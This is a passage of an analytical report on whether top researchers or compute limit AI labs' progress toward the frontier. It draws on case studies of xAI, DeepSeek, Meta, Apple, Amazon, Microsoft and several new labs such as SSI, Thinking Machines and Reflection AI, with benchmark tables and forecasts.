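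How far DeepSeek appears to trail depends on the test. The same model scored 45 on the previous version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)*. Artificial Analysis then changed several of the tests, so that 60% of the index is based on private questions or answers. This widened the lead of the best model over Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best from a developer of open models, from 3 points to 12. The old index may have hidden some of the gap because developers could prepare for public tests. But the new tests also differ in subject and difficulty, so the nine extra points can't all be attributed to preparation.

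DeepSeek's record is strong evidence about getting near the frontier but weaker evidence about staying there. Its able team, most of whom had no recorded American affiliation, came within about four months of OpenAI after a final training run on about 2,000 slowed-down chips. Nearly two years later, with apparently the same core team, DeepSeek was further behind. The obvious explanation is a shortage of compute, since American companies could buy the newest chips freely and DeepSeek could not. But DeepSeek hasn't published its budget for experiments, and a team can also fall behind because its rivals have hired more good people.

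### How xAI caught up

Musk's co-founders at xAI had better-known records than DeepSeek's researchers. Jimmy Ba co-wrote the 2014 paper on Adam, a widely used training method. The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) calls that paper the most cited in AI. Igor Babuschkin came from DeepMind and Christian Szegedy from Google, and others had worked at Microsoft and OpenAI.

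Musk announced xAI in July 2023, and the company introduced its first model, Grok-1, that November. By xAI's figures, Grok-1 scored 73% on MMLU, a little better than the model behind the original ChatGPT (70%) and well below GPT-4 (86%). In 2024 xAI built the Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days, which removed much of the delay in getting chips running that normally protects incumbents.

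xAI trained Grok 3 on Colossus and released it in February 2025. An early version took first place on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. Grok 4 followed in July and scored 73 on the Intelligence Index of the time, ahead of OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 70 each. OpenAI's GPT-5 overtook it about a month later.

Most of the co-founders were at xAI throughout this rise, while its compute grew enormously. Compute looks like the binding constraint, at least between Grok-1 and Grok 3. The team also had 15 more months to learn from its mistakes and hire people, so the extra compute doesn't explain all of the improvement, but the same team probably wouldn't have reached first place without it.

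### The reversal in 2026

xAI's co-founders began to leave in 2024. Five had gone by the end of January 2026, and four more left in February and early March, judging by the counts in *Elon Musk admits xAI 'wasn't built right' as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). About a dozen senior engineers had also left. The last two co-founders, pretraining lead Manuel Kroiss and Musk's operational deputy Ross Nordeen, had reportedly gone by 28 March. The Information later counted more than 50 departures since February among the researchers and engineers working on Grok. Meta and Thinking Machines hired some of them.

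Over the same period, Musk became increasingly open about xAI's problems. On 13 March he wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and needed rebuilding. His rocket company, SpaceX, had bought xAI in February. When SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the coding company Cursor, he told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind (The Information, *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*). In August he briefly renamed a group chat of several hundred AI engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete", according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Chinese in IT之家's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026). Mike Nicolls, who heads the AI unit, told staff several times in November that it was behind Anthropic.

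SpaceX has been renting chips to competitors since May 2026, and the unit, now called SpaceXSI, brings in more than half of SpaceX's revenue. Kitson (2026), in *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate*, puts Anthropic's payments at around $3.1 billion a month. IT之家 adds that this is the price once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, and that Anthropic expected delivery to be complete in December 2026. Google has agreed to pay $920 million a month from October for about 110,000 Nvidia chips.

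So the company's compute grew while its leading researchers left, and its position got worse. That should happen if researchers are the binding constraint, whereas its position should have improved if compute is. Comparing the company with its earlier self also has an advantage over comparing it with rivals, because its owner and much of its equipment stayed the same.

The most telling evidence is from 2025, before the mass departures, when xAI was using less than half of Colossus's capacity. Several executives suggested renting out the idle chips to recover some of the cost, but Musk refused until Anthropic approached him in April 2026. A lab with idle chips would gain little from adding more, but it might gain a lot from more people who could use them well.

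Anthropic, by contrast, had too few chips for its work and was ready to pay a competitor billions for more. Compute therefore limited Anthropic in 2026, but apparently not xAI. xAI may have lacked elite researchers, an organisation able to use them, or customers. Anthropic needs many of its chips to serve its users, and Grok had less demand to meet.

### Other things that changed at xAI

The order of events is the strongest evidence against blaming xAI's decline on the departures. Musk admitted on 13 March that the company's coding tools could not compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's. A model takes many months to develop, so those tools must mostly have reflected decisions from 2025, when at least six of the eleven co-founders were still there. Ba reportedly left amid tension over demands to improve the models' performance. At least some of the researchers seem to have left because the company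 was falling behind, in which case their departures can't have started the decline.

The Information's count of more than 50 departures includes people whom the company laid off or fired. Musk described the exits as part of a planned reorganisation, saying that some people suit the early stage of a company better than the later ones. He has an interest in saying so, but if it is even partly true, the people who left were on average less useful to the company than their titles suggest, and losing them should have done less harm.

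Management may explain both the departures and the results. Musk required some engineers to justify their need for expensive chips every week, and warned that anyone who wasted them while the company was behind could lose their job. The Next Web argued that his style works very well for building hardware but less well for research, where the best people have plenty of other offers. If so, xAI could have had enough elite researchers in 2025 and still done badly because of how they were managed. The merger with SpaceX happened in the same weeks as the fastest departures. It brought a new parent company and preparations for a June stock market flotation, after which SpaceX had to show investors a profit.

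xAI also spread its people over many products. It built an animated AI girlfriend, an image and video generator with a team of 60, and Macrohard, an attempt at an agent that could do any office job. Macrohard stalled in March when the co-founder who had been running it for a few weeks left. By November SpaceX had closed the girlfriend project, broken up the image team and moved engineers from a similar office-work project to the core Grok models and coding. A lab that puts good researchers on side projects can fall behind on its main model without losing anyone.

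It isn't even clear that the remaining researchers had more compute. Musk has spoken of more than a million added AI chips, but SpaceX rents many of them out. If Anthropic pays the same price per chip as Google, its $3.1 billion a month will rent about 370,000, and the two customers together will have about 480,000. SpaceX would then keep more than 500,000 for itself, well over the 200,000 or so in Colossus in March. These estimates are rough because the contracts may cover different chips at different prices. They also don't show how many of the remaining chips go to research, and the weekly reports suggest that researchers had a harder time getting them than before. Once a competitor will pay for every spare chip, the company gives up rental income whenever it uses chips for experiments.

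SpaceX had also hired new people, including two engineers who joined from Cursor in early 2026, before SpaceX bought Cursor. Musk was also going back through rejected job applications. Because of the new hires, the number of people who left is a poor measure of how much talent SpaceX lost.

The remaining staff could still build a serious model. SpaceX released Grok 4.7 in September 2026, six months after the last co-founders had left, and credited its performance to a new base model and harder reinforcement learning tasks. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that in the company's own tests, the model scored well ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on legal and chip design tasks, but behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chip design. When Artificial Analysis updated its index a month later, Anthropic and OpenAI models took the first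 five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with a score of 50. If Grok 4.7 was included, it scored 50 at most.

xAI trained a new base model after all its founding researchers had left, so a lab's ability does not depend entirely on its founders. Either they had taught enough people, or the company found replacements. But xAI went from first in mid-2025 to no longer being among the leaders in late 2026, despite having more chips than nearly anyone. This rules out the claim that chips alone keep a lab at the frontier. It is weaker evidence that losing top researchers set xAI back, because poor management could have caused the same decline even if every co-founder had stayed.

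### Three companies chosen because they succeeded

The histories of Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI don't show how much founders from leading labs improve a company's chances of reaching the frontier. Two of the three had such founders, but all three are well known because they got close, and nobody has counted the companies with similar founders that didn't. Suppose, using invented totals, that 30 companies started in 2023 with founders from leading labs and 300 started without them, and that only these three got close. The success rate would be 2 in 30 with such founders and 1 in 300 without, a twentyfold difference. If 200 companies had such founders instead of 30, the difference would be only threefold. The three histories fit both cases equally well.

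The cases are more useful against claims that something is impossible, because one counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. DeepSeek got near the frontier while recruiting at most a few people from the American leaders. xAI went from newcomer to first place in 19 months, though it had both famous researchers and an enormous cluster.

These three cases don't show which input xAI could have done without, able researchers or chips. All three companies had able researchers from the start and the money to give them chips, so none succeeded with plenty of one input and hardly any of the other. DeepSeek and Mistral come closest, with far fewer chips than xAI, and neither reached first place. That pattern is consistent with compute limiting who reaches first place, but with only three companies, it could easily be luck.

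The date when these companies started also makes their speed a poor guide to how long a new entrant would take now. All three started when GPT-4 was the leading model, and Mistral could become known with a model of 7 billion parameters. A company founded in 2026 can copy three more years of published methods, but it has to catch up with leaders who spend tens of billions of dollars a year on compute.

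Choosing companies at their best moment also makes their later decline look more meaningful than it is. Ranking first takes ability but also some luck, such as a good training run or a release just before a rival's. A company picked because it once had that luck will usually do worse afterwards, even if nobody leaves. Grok 4 led by three points for about a month, so some of xAI's fall from first place would probably have happened even if all eleven co-founders had stayed.

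## Large companies with money and chips that fell behind

Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft can each pay for far more chips than an ordinary start-up can, but none of them had the best model in early December 2026. If money and chips were enough, at least one of them should have had it. These four are a better test than Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI, which became famous by getting close to the frontier. The four large companies were already famous, so their AI efforts would have been visible whether or not they succeeded.

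A company with money and chips may fall behind because it lacks experienced researchers. It may also organise good researchers badly, commit too late, or decide to use another company's models. Meta is the most useful case because it failed, spent billions of dollars on new people and tried again.

### Meta's failure with Llama 4

Meta had plenty of chips. In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the company would own about 350,000 H100s by the end of the year. That is about 170 times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3's final training run. Meta uses many of its chips to select posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram, but that October Zuckerberg said it was training Llama 4, its next language model, on more than 100,000 H100s.

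Meta had people as well as money and chips. Its paper on Llama 3 (2024) credits more than 500 contributors. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by the research firm SemiAnalysis, counts two Llama 3 models among the best open ones when they were released. Rao's remark that Meta had "basically caught up" dates from the same year.

Llama 4 followed in April 2025, and critics widely panned it, according to *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026). Meta later admitted that some of its published test scores came from unreleased, specialised versions of the model.

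The loss of researchers may only partly explain why Meta fell behind. The first LLaMA paper had 14 authors, and Business Insider reported in May 2025 that only three still worked at Meta. But four of the 14 had already gone to Mistral by September 2023, and Meta did well with Llama 3 without them.

Meta also had a published method to copy. In January 2025, three months before Llama 4 came out, DeepSeek described how it had trained R1 to reason. That may have been too late to change Llama 4, but Meta did not release a reasoning model until April 2026.

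Two accounts put more weight on how Meta made decisions. An earlier SemiAnalysis report, *Meta Superintelligence* (2025), examined Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, which Meta announced but never released. Engineers changed the source of the training data and an important part of the design partway through the training run. Research teams disagreed about which direction to take, leaders failed to choose, and some features went into the full-size run without proper small-scale tests. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that Zuckerberg had pressed the Llama team to move faster, and that the team had responded by choosing safe, proven ideas over new ones. LeCun was not a neutral source, since he had long been sceptical of language models and was starting his own company.

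The two accounts partly conflict, since SemiAnalysis described untested features and LeCun described too much caution. But both concern decisions that elite researchers make, such as which ideas deserve a large training run. Meta either had too few people who could make those decisions well or didn't let the right people make them, and it is hard to tell which from outside the company.

### What Meta bought

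In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, a supplier of training data. It put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Kan and colleagues regard the deal as a way to hire Wang and the best people from one of Scale's research groups. Meta also spent over $1 billion to buy out Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross's venture fund. By the end of June it had reportedly hired at least 14 researchers, most of them from OpenAI. Tulloch, who had at first turned Meta down, joined later.

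Meta says its new team rebuilt its methods from the ground up over nine months. Its first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) placed it fourth, behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. It did well on reasoning and images but less well on long tasks that a model carries out by itself. But Kan and colleagues point out that two Chinese open models from about the same time beat it on most tests.

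About ten months after it began hiring, Meta had gone from a dud to somewhere near the frontier. Training people from scratch would have taken far longer, if Luan's three or four years are typical. OpenAI, which had lost the most people in the first wave, was still one of the two leading labs in July 2026. It evidently had enough good researchers to lose some and stay near the top, so a new contender did not have to displace an old one.

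Meta says it can now match Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, with less than a tenth of the compute. This is less impressive than it sounds, because compute needs fall quickly for everyone. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A competent follower with no star researchers might therefore have saved as much in the year between the two models. Meta gave only a lower bound, so its real saving could be larger.

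### New managers, new data and new chips

Meta made many other changes while it was hiring. In March 2026 it created a second AI organisation under Maher Saba, who reports to the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, rather than to Wang. In late May it assigned about 3,000 engineers, including 70% of its new graduates, to create reinforcement learning tasks full-time. Each task needs an assignment, a software environment where the model can attempt it, and a reliable way to score the result. Meta also began recording employees' screens, keystrokes and mouse movements so that its engineers could base tasks on real office work.

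Kan and colleagues consider this data work Meta's most underrated advantage. Mercor, one of the largest suppliers of such data, logged about 2.5 million hours of expert work in the second quarter of 2026. Meta's 3,000 engineers would work about 1.6 million hours a quarter at 40 hours a week. Mechanize, a smaller supplier, pays software engineers over $400,000 a year and expects one good task a week from each. At that pace, Meta's engineers would produce about 156,000 tasks a year.

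Competent engineers can do most of this work, and Meta has tens of thousands of them. If the tasks improve its models as much as Kan and colleagues expect, a rich company can make up for some missing elite researchers with ordinary staff, which should be impossible if the argument about researchers is right. The engineers may be less enthusiastic, since Weiss (2026) reports in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* that some people saw the data collection as mind-numbing.

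The new researchers and new management are the most likely causes of Meta's recovery, but because they arrived together, nobody can say how much each contributed. The 3,000 engineers started too late to affect Muse Spark, and had only about six weeks before its first update, Muse Spark 1.1, on 9 July. Extra chips probably explain little of Muse Spark's success, because Meta built it as a small model and already had an enormous cluster for Llama 4.

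Chips probably mattered more for Meta's next models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which it trained at Prometheus, a group of 27 data centres in Ohio, and released on 12 October. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) compares Muse Wonder Full with Muse Spark 1.3 on unfamiliar tasks and on tasks similar to those Meta had trained for. Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than expected from its score on the familiar ones, which Meta attributes to the larger base model.

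### How far behind Meta was in November 2026

Artificial Analysis changed its Intelligence Index several times in 2026, so scores from different versions cannot be compared. VentureBeat reported that one overhaul cut the top models' scores from 73 to 50 or below. Two of Meta's models also lost points without becoming worse. Muse Spark scored 52 in April, but 43 after Artificial Analysis gave more weight in June to tasks that models carry out by themselves. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 when it came out in September, but its Artificial Analysis page later showed 37.

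Even small changes in grading can affect how models compare. In August, Artificial Analysis began using a better AI model to grade answers. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2's rose by 2.7.

It is safer to compare Meta with the best model on the same version. The figures in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) and *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), and from OODA Loop's *Muse Spark 1.2*. The best score for November is from Artificial Analysis' page on *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

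| Date in 2026 | Meta's model | Score | Best score at the time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | 60 | 9 |
| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 | 61 | 7 |
| Early September | Muse Spark 1.3 (preview) | 62 | 66 | 4 |
| November | Muse Wonder | 44 | 65 | 21 |

Meta came closest on 2 September, when only two Anthropic models scored higher than its Muse Spark 1.3. But the largest single part of Meta's gain came from one test of banking tasks, on which its score had risen from 35% to 52% in a month. Artificial Analysis replaced that test five days later. Within those five days, it also published its first results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which took third place from Muse Spark.

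The increase in the gap from 4 points to 21 exaggerates how much ground Meta lost. The October changes to the index also widened the best model's lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro. The score of 44 is for Muse Wonder, and Muse Wonder Full may be better. It had the best score on one of the nine tests, the one with questions about long PDF documents. Still, none of the six highest-scoring models that Artificial Analysis listed in late October were from Meta.

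Muse Wonder was also expensive to run. It cost $6.95 per task on the index, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 11 points higher for $1.27. Meta did better with small models. Its Muse Ember matched Claude Haiku 5.5's score at about a third of the cost.

Seventeen months after the Scale deal, the researchers Meta had hired had brought it close to the frontier, and very close for a few days, but not level with the leaders. xAI took 19 months to go from launch to first place, though the rivals it had to overtake were weaker.

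### SemiAnalysis's forecast for Meta

In July 2026 Kan and colleagues wrote that a true frontier model requires data, talent and compute. They believed Meta was the only big cloud company or new lab on course to be world class at all three, and so had the best chance of catching Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta was building five data centre sites of at least a gigawatt each, and they projected that it would have more AI compute than either rival by the end of the year. Much of that would go to advertising and recommendations. But even counting only the sites they could confidently assign to Wang's unit, they expected the unit's training compute to be comparable to the two leaders' through 2026 and 2027.

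They thought it "very possible" that Meta would be better than Google within six months, but predicted that even if all went well, Meta would not catch up with Anthropic or OpenAI before the end of 2026.

The first prediction was correct in early September, when Muse Spark 1.3 was ahead of every Google model, but it stopped being correct on 28 October, when Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis index. In November, Muse Wonder scored 44, below even Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, which scored 50. The six months run until January 2027, so Meta still had a little time to catch up. The caution about Anthropic and OpenAI was justified.

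Kan and colleagues were wrong to say that Google had "faded dramatically". Their judgement seemed fair that month, because Artificial Analysis named six labs with a model scoring above 50 and Google was not one of them. Google then reached the top within four months. It already had its own chips and a large research staff, and unlike Meta, it did not replace its whole AI team to recover.

If the estimate of Meta's training compute is roughly right, Meta was behind in November 2026 even though it had about as much compute as the leaders and had hired researchers from them. But the comparison isn't quite fair, since Prometheus was only partly running in July and a model released in October depends on the chips its developer had months earlier. A team that has worked together for only a year may also need more time to learn what its rivals learned over several model generations.

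Meta's organisation may also be holding it back. Weiss describes staff who felt whiplashed by the changes. Kan and colleagues report that Meta hired three computing infrastructure specialists from OpenAI in April 2026, and that one had left by July because of the culture in that part of the company. They say they would lose much of their confidence in Meta if it signed an irreversible long-term contract to sell compute, disbanded the new data organisation or let its top researchers leave. Meta could do any of these and still have all the money it needs to compete.

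### Amazon, Apple and Microsoft

The other three companies tried less hard to build the best general-purpose model themselves. None was among the six labs Artificial Analysis named in July, and none led any of the nine tests in its October index. All three could also use a partner's models, so falling behind hurt them less than it hurt Meta.

Apple had the money but did not spend it on AI chips. In its 2025 financial year, it spent about $90 billion buying back its own shares and about $13 billion on all capital investment. The New York Times reported in April 2025 that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, had approved doubling the AI team's chip budget in 2023, but that the finance chief had then cut the increase by more than half. At the time, Apple's data centres had about 50,000 AI chips, most of them old. Apple also had few researchers to spare. Its foundation models team numbered roughly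 100, according to Bloomberg, and the team's head left for Meta in July 2025. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would be based on Google's Gemini. Apple was short of both chips and people, but it could have paid for far more of either, so late commitment explains its position better than a worldwide shortage does.

Amazon runs the largest cloud business in the world and designs its own AI chips, but its researchers did not always get the chips they needed. In June 2024 Fortune spoke to more than a dozen former employees who had worked on Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. They said the team lacked enough data and access to the necessary chips, and that the company gave priority to AI products for its cloud customers.

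By late 2024 Amazon had also committed $8 billion to Anthropic, whose models it sells to its cloud customers. That year Amazon hired Luan and most of Adept's technical staff, so it gained experienced people to go with its chips. But Luan's lab focused on agents, which operate software for a user, and Amazon built its main Nova models outside that lab.

On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests. Amazon aimed for a cheap American alternative to Chinese open models, so Ergo is weak evidence about the best model Amazon could build.

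Microsoft fell behind even though it had chips, money and legal access to much of OpenAI's technology. In 2024 it also hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection, including Mustafa Suleyman, who became head of its consumer AI business. Kan and colleagues argue that Microsoft failed to use its access to OpenAI's technology effectively and wasted the early lead of its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot. If they are right, access to a leader's know-how isn't enough if a company isn't organised to use it well.

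Microsoft said it had chosen to follow. Suleyman told CNBC in April 2025 that it made sense to build models three to six months behind the best because they would cost less. That August, Microsoft introduced MAI-1-preview, trained on about 15,000 H100s, over seven times the number of chips used in DeepSeek V3's final run. The model entered Chatbot Arena in 13th place. Microsoft might have been content with that ranking if it was following by choice, but it could have given the same explanation if it had tried to lead and failed.

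Until October 2025, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI also prevented it from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own. A year after the two companies removed that restriction, Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub introduced Copilot Fusion, which coordinates models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft still relied on its partners, but it had been free to compete for less time than Meta had spent rebuilding.

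## New labs with leading researchers and fewer chips

Since 2024, some of the most admired AI researchers have left large labs to found their own. Their companies started with the kind of researchers Meta spent billions to hire, but with far fewer chips than Meta. If researchers are the binding constraint, these companies should reach the frontier anyway.

Three of the new labs, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI, have each raised at least $2 billion. Most of the table's figures for staff and money come from *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, and from its pages on each lab. The scores are from the current version of the Intelligence Index, on which the best model in November 2026 scored 65.

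| | SSI | Thinking Machines | Reflection AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | June 2024 | February 2025 | March 2024 |
| Staff | About 50 | About 60 in May 2025 | About 230 |
| Money raised | About $8 billion | Over $2 billion | About $4.6 billion |
| Chips | Google's, with about ten times as much compute to come from Nvidia | Google's cloud, with at least a gigawatt of Nvidia systems due from early 2027 | Rented from SpaceX and Nebius |
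| First model | None by late November 2026 | Inkling, after 17 months | Beam, after 31 months |
| Best score, November 2026 | None | 31 | 18 |

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever is among the field's clearest examples of an elite researcher. NVIDIA (2026) credits him with contributing to AlexNet, an early breakthrough in image recognition, and to OpenAI's GPT models, and with leading the research behind the company's reasoning models. He founded SSI with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, and they promised a single product, a safe superintelligence, with no releases before it. FutureSearch noted that by 26 November 2026 SSI had published no model, paper or demonstration. This is consistent with the founders' plan, so it isn't evidence of failure.

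Sutskever's comments suggest that SSI needed more chips for its next step. In July 2026, Nvidia invested a reported $5 billion in SSI, according to eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever's SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026), and gave it access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next-generation chips. SSI expects to have ten times as much compute within 12 months, according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026). Sutskever said that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up" and that a big Nvidia computer would let it do so. Nvidia saw some of SSI's research before investing, which few outsiders have, but it also stands to sell SSI the chips.

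It is less clear how many elite researchers SSI has besides Sutskever. FutureSearch could verify only two people there as former senior staff of the three biggest labs. Gross left for Meta in June 2025, after Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI (FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*).

### Thinking Machines

Mira Murati started Thinking Machines with about two dozen researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind. The lab released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. Inkling scored 41 on the index at the time, compared with 60 for the best model, and ranked thirteenth of roughly a hundred models. xAI had taken only two months longer to reach first place than Thinking Machines took to release Inkling.

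Thinking Machines said it wasn't trying to come first. It told customers that Inkling was not the strongest model available and sold it as a base for them to adapt. It trained Inkling from scratch, but in the last phase it used data generated by other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026)).

The second generation was much better. Inkling 2 Small, released on 5 November, scored 31 on the new index, 18 points more than Inkling Small, which was released just over three months earlier (Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026)). It was about level with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and five points above Mistral's Large 4. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) attributes the gain to improvements throughout training, including more efficient pretraining and a large run of reinforcement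 learning. In the company's own test of 69 exercises in speeding up code for AI chips, the model solved 54 on average, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63.

The company made these gains while losing some of its best-known people. Tulloch left for Meta in late 2025. In January 2026 two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, went back to OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz, another member of the founding team. Lilian Weng followed in July. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) gives several likely reasons why new labs struggle to keep people. They can't offer many employees the cash that Meta or OpenAI can, their shares are a riskier bet, they may have trouble getting enough chips, and they have few products. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the staff told Kahn and Goldman that the January departures were mostly about money.

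Inkling 2 Small came out after all of these departures. Some of the work must have started earlier, but the company evidently still had enough capable people to finish a much better model.

### Reflection AI

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, both from DeepMind, spent Reflection's first year on coding agents. They turned to building a frontier open model in October 2025, when they raised $2 billion. Their main training cluster only came online in June 2026. Reflection rents it from SpaceX for about $150 million a month, on a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice (FutureSearch). At the price Google pays SpaceX, that amount would rent about 18,000 chips. The rent alone would take about two and a half years to use up everything Reflection has raised.

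Reflection's Beam followed in October. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that Reflection used 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks. That is about 7 million chip-hours, two and a half times as many as DeepSeek used for V3's entire final run, and Reflection's chips were much faster. Reflection was short of chips compared with Anthropic, but not compared with DeepSeek in 2024.

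Beam's results were modest. In Reflection's own tests, it did about as well as GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from July that its developer had already replaced (Forlini, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, 2026). In late November, Beam scored 18 on the index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, scored 46 or 47 (FutureSearch). Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini, which can run on a MacBook, scored 20 (Artificial Analysis, *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer*, 2026).

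Reflection had raised more money than Thinking Machines, yet its model, Beam, did worse than the similarly sized Inkling 2 Small. One possible reason is that Reflection penalised Beam during training for using unnecessary tokens, to make it cheap to run, though Antonoglou denied that this had made Beam perform worse. Thinking Machines may also have had more compute, but it hasn't published how much it used. Its founders' years of building OpenAI's language models may have helped more than experience at DeepMind did. Reflection also had only four months with its new cluster.

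Other new labs are pursuing methods that language model rankings don't measure. David Silver, who left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, wants systems to learn from their own experience instead of human data. LeCun's AMI Labs builds models that predict how an environment will change, because he doesn't think language models can reach human-level intelligence. Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop aims to automate research and may become a customer of the frontier labs rather than a rival. A low score for any of these labs would be weak evidence about whether its founders lacked chips or ability.

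### Inflection AI and the UK's merger decision

Inflection AI is an older example whose outcome is clearer. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started it in 2022 with Karén Simonyan, another DeepMind researcher, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. It raised about $1.5 billion, planned a cluster of 22,000 H100s and trained Inflection-2 on 5,000 of them. In March 2024, with about 70 employees, it reported that Inflection-2.5 came close to the performance of GPT-4, then a year old, with 40% of the training compute.

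Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of their staff. It reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a licence to use its models. Inflection had enough chips and skilled staff to get within about a year of the leader, by its own tests. But it hadn't found a way to make money from its free chatbot, Pi, and the next generation of models was going to cost far more. This fits a shortage of capital better than a shortage of researchers.

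The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) then had to decide whether hiring a team could count as a merger. Under British law, a merger joins two enterprises, and an enterprise means "the activities, or part of the activities, of a business". In September 2024 the CMA decided that the team, its know-how and the licence amounted to an enterprise, because they gave Microsoft the core of Inflection's ability to develop models and chatbots, even though Microsoft hadn't bought Inflection, which continued to exist with new managers. The CMA still cleared the deal, because Pi had few British users and Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.

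The CMA was applying a legal test, not measuring what limits a lab. Still, its reasoning supports the objection that the ability to build models belongs to teams rather than individuals, and suggests that a team can take that ability to a new employer.

The move did not take Microsoft to the frontier. In June 2026, Microsoft AI (2026) described its MAI-Thinking-1 model as competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not Anthropic's best model. Microsoft had far more chips than Inflection, but for much of the time after the move, its agreement with OpenAI limited what the team could attempt.

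### How reputation buys chips

Famous researchers rarely lack money for long. Radical Ventures, an investor in such labs, points out that SSI raised its first $1 billion within four months, without a public plan. OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion in the seven years between OpenAI's founding and ChatGPT's release, and SSI alone has now raised more than that. Radical Ventures counts over 40 new labs led by researchers, with $40 billion between them. It thinks guaranteed access to compute over several years, rather than capital, is now their real constraint.

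Nvidia is one of the main sources of both. It has invested in all three of the labs in the table, and it was in talks to supply about half of a $5–6 billion funding round for Thinking Machines (Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*).

If Thinking Machines reaches the frontier in 2028 on its new Nvidia systems, it will be hard to tell how much the chips contributed and how much the founders did, because the founders' reputations attracted the chips. Hiring a famous scientist might be the fastest way for a new lab to get chips, even if a less famous one could run the lab just as well. Investors can see a person's record much more easily than their ability, and the superstar effect may exaggerate small differences in reputation as it does in pay.

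Reputation could therefore limit the number of labs even if ability is common. If 1,000 people could lead a frontier project but investors would trust only 30 of them with billions of dollars, at most 30 projects could get funded. Investors don't seem to be that selective, since they have already funded more than 40 labs, but most of those labs have far too little money for frontier-scale compute.

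A lab that loses researchers can also lose funding. Thinking Machines was discussing a valuation of $50 billion in late 2025, but those talks reportedly collapsed after the January departures (FutureSearch's *Forecasting Thinking Machines Lab's Revenue and Valuation*). By September 2026, when it had a model to show and more revenue, it was in talks again at $40 billion or more, although nobody had reported a completed deal by 25 November. Having a working product may have restored some of the confidence investors lost when the researchers left.

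### FutureSearch's forecasts

FutureSearch has forecast when each lab will first have a frontier model, meaning one that ranks in the top five on a recognised index. If a lab releases nothing, its model counts only if reporting and independent experts establish that it is that good. The ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The last column gives the medians from FutureSearch's pages on the individual labs, which mention later events and so are probably more recent.

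| Lab | Compute at end of 2028, median forecast | Frontier model, median forecast | Range | Median on the lab's own page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | 0.29 GW | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 | June 2030 |
| Thinking Machines | 0.9 GW | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 | June 2030 |
| Reflection AI | 0.12 GW | October 2031 | June 2028 to never | June 2034 |

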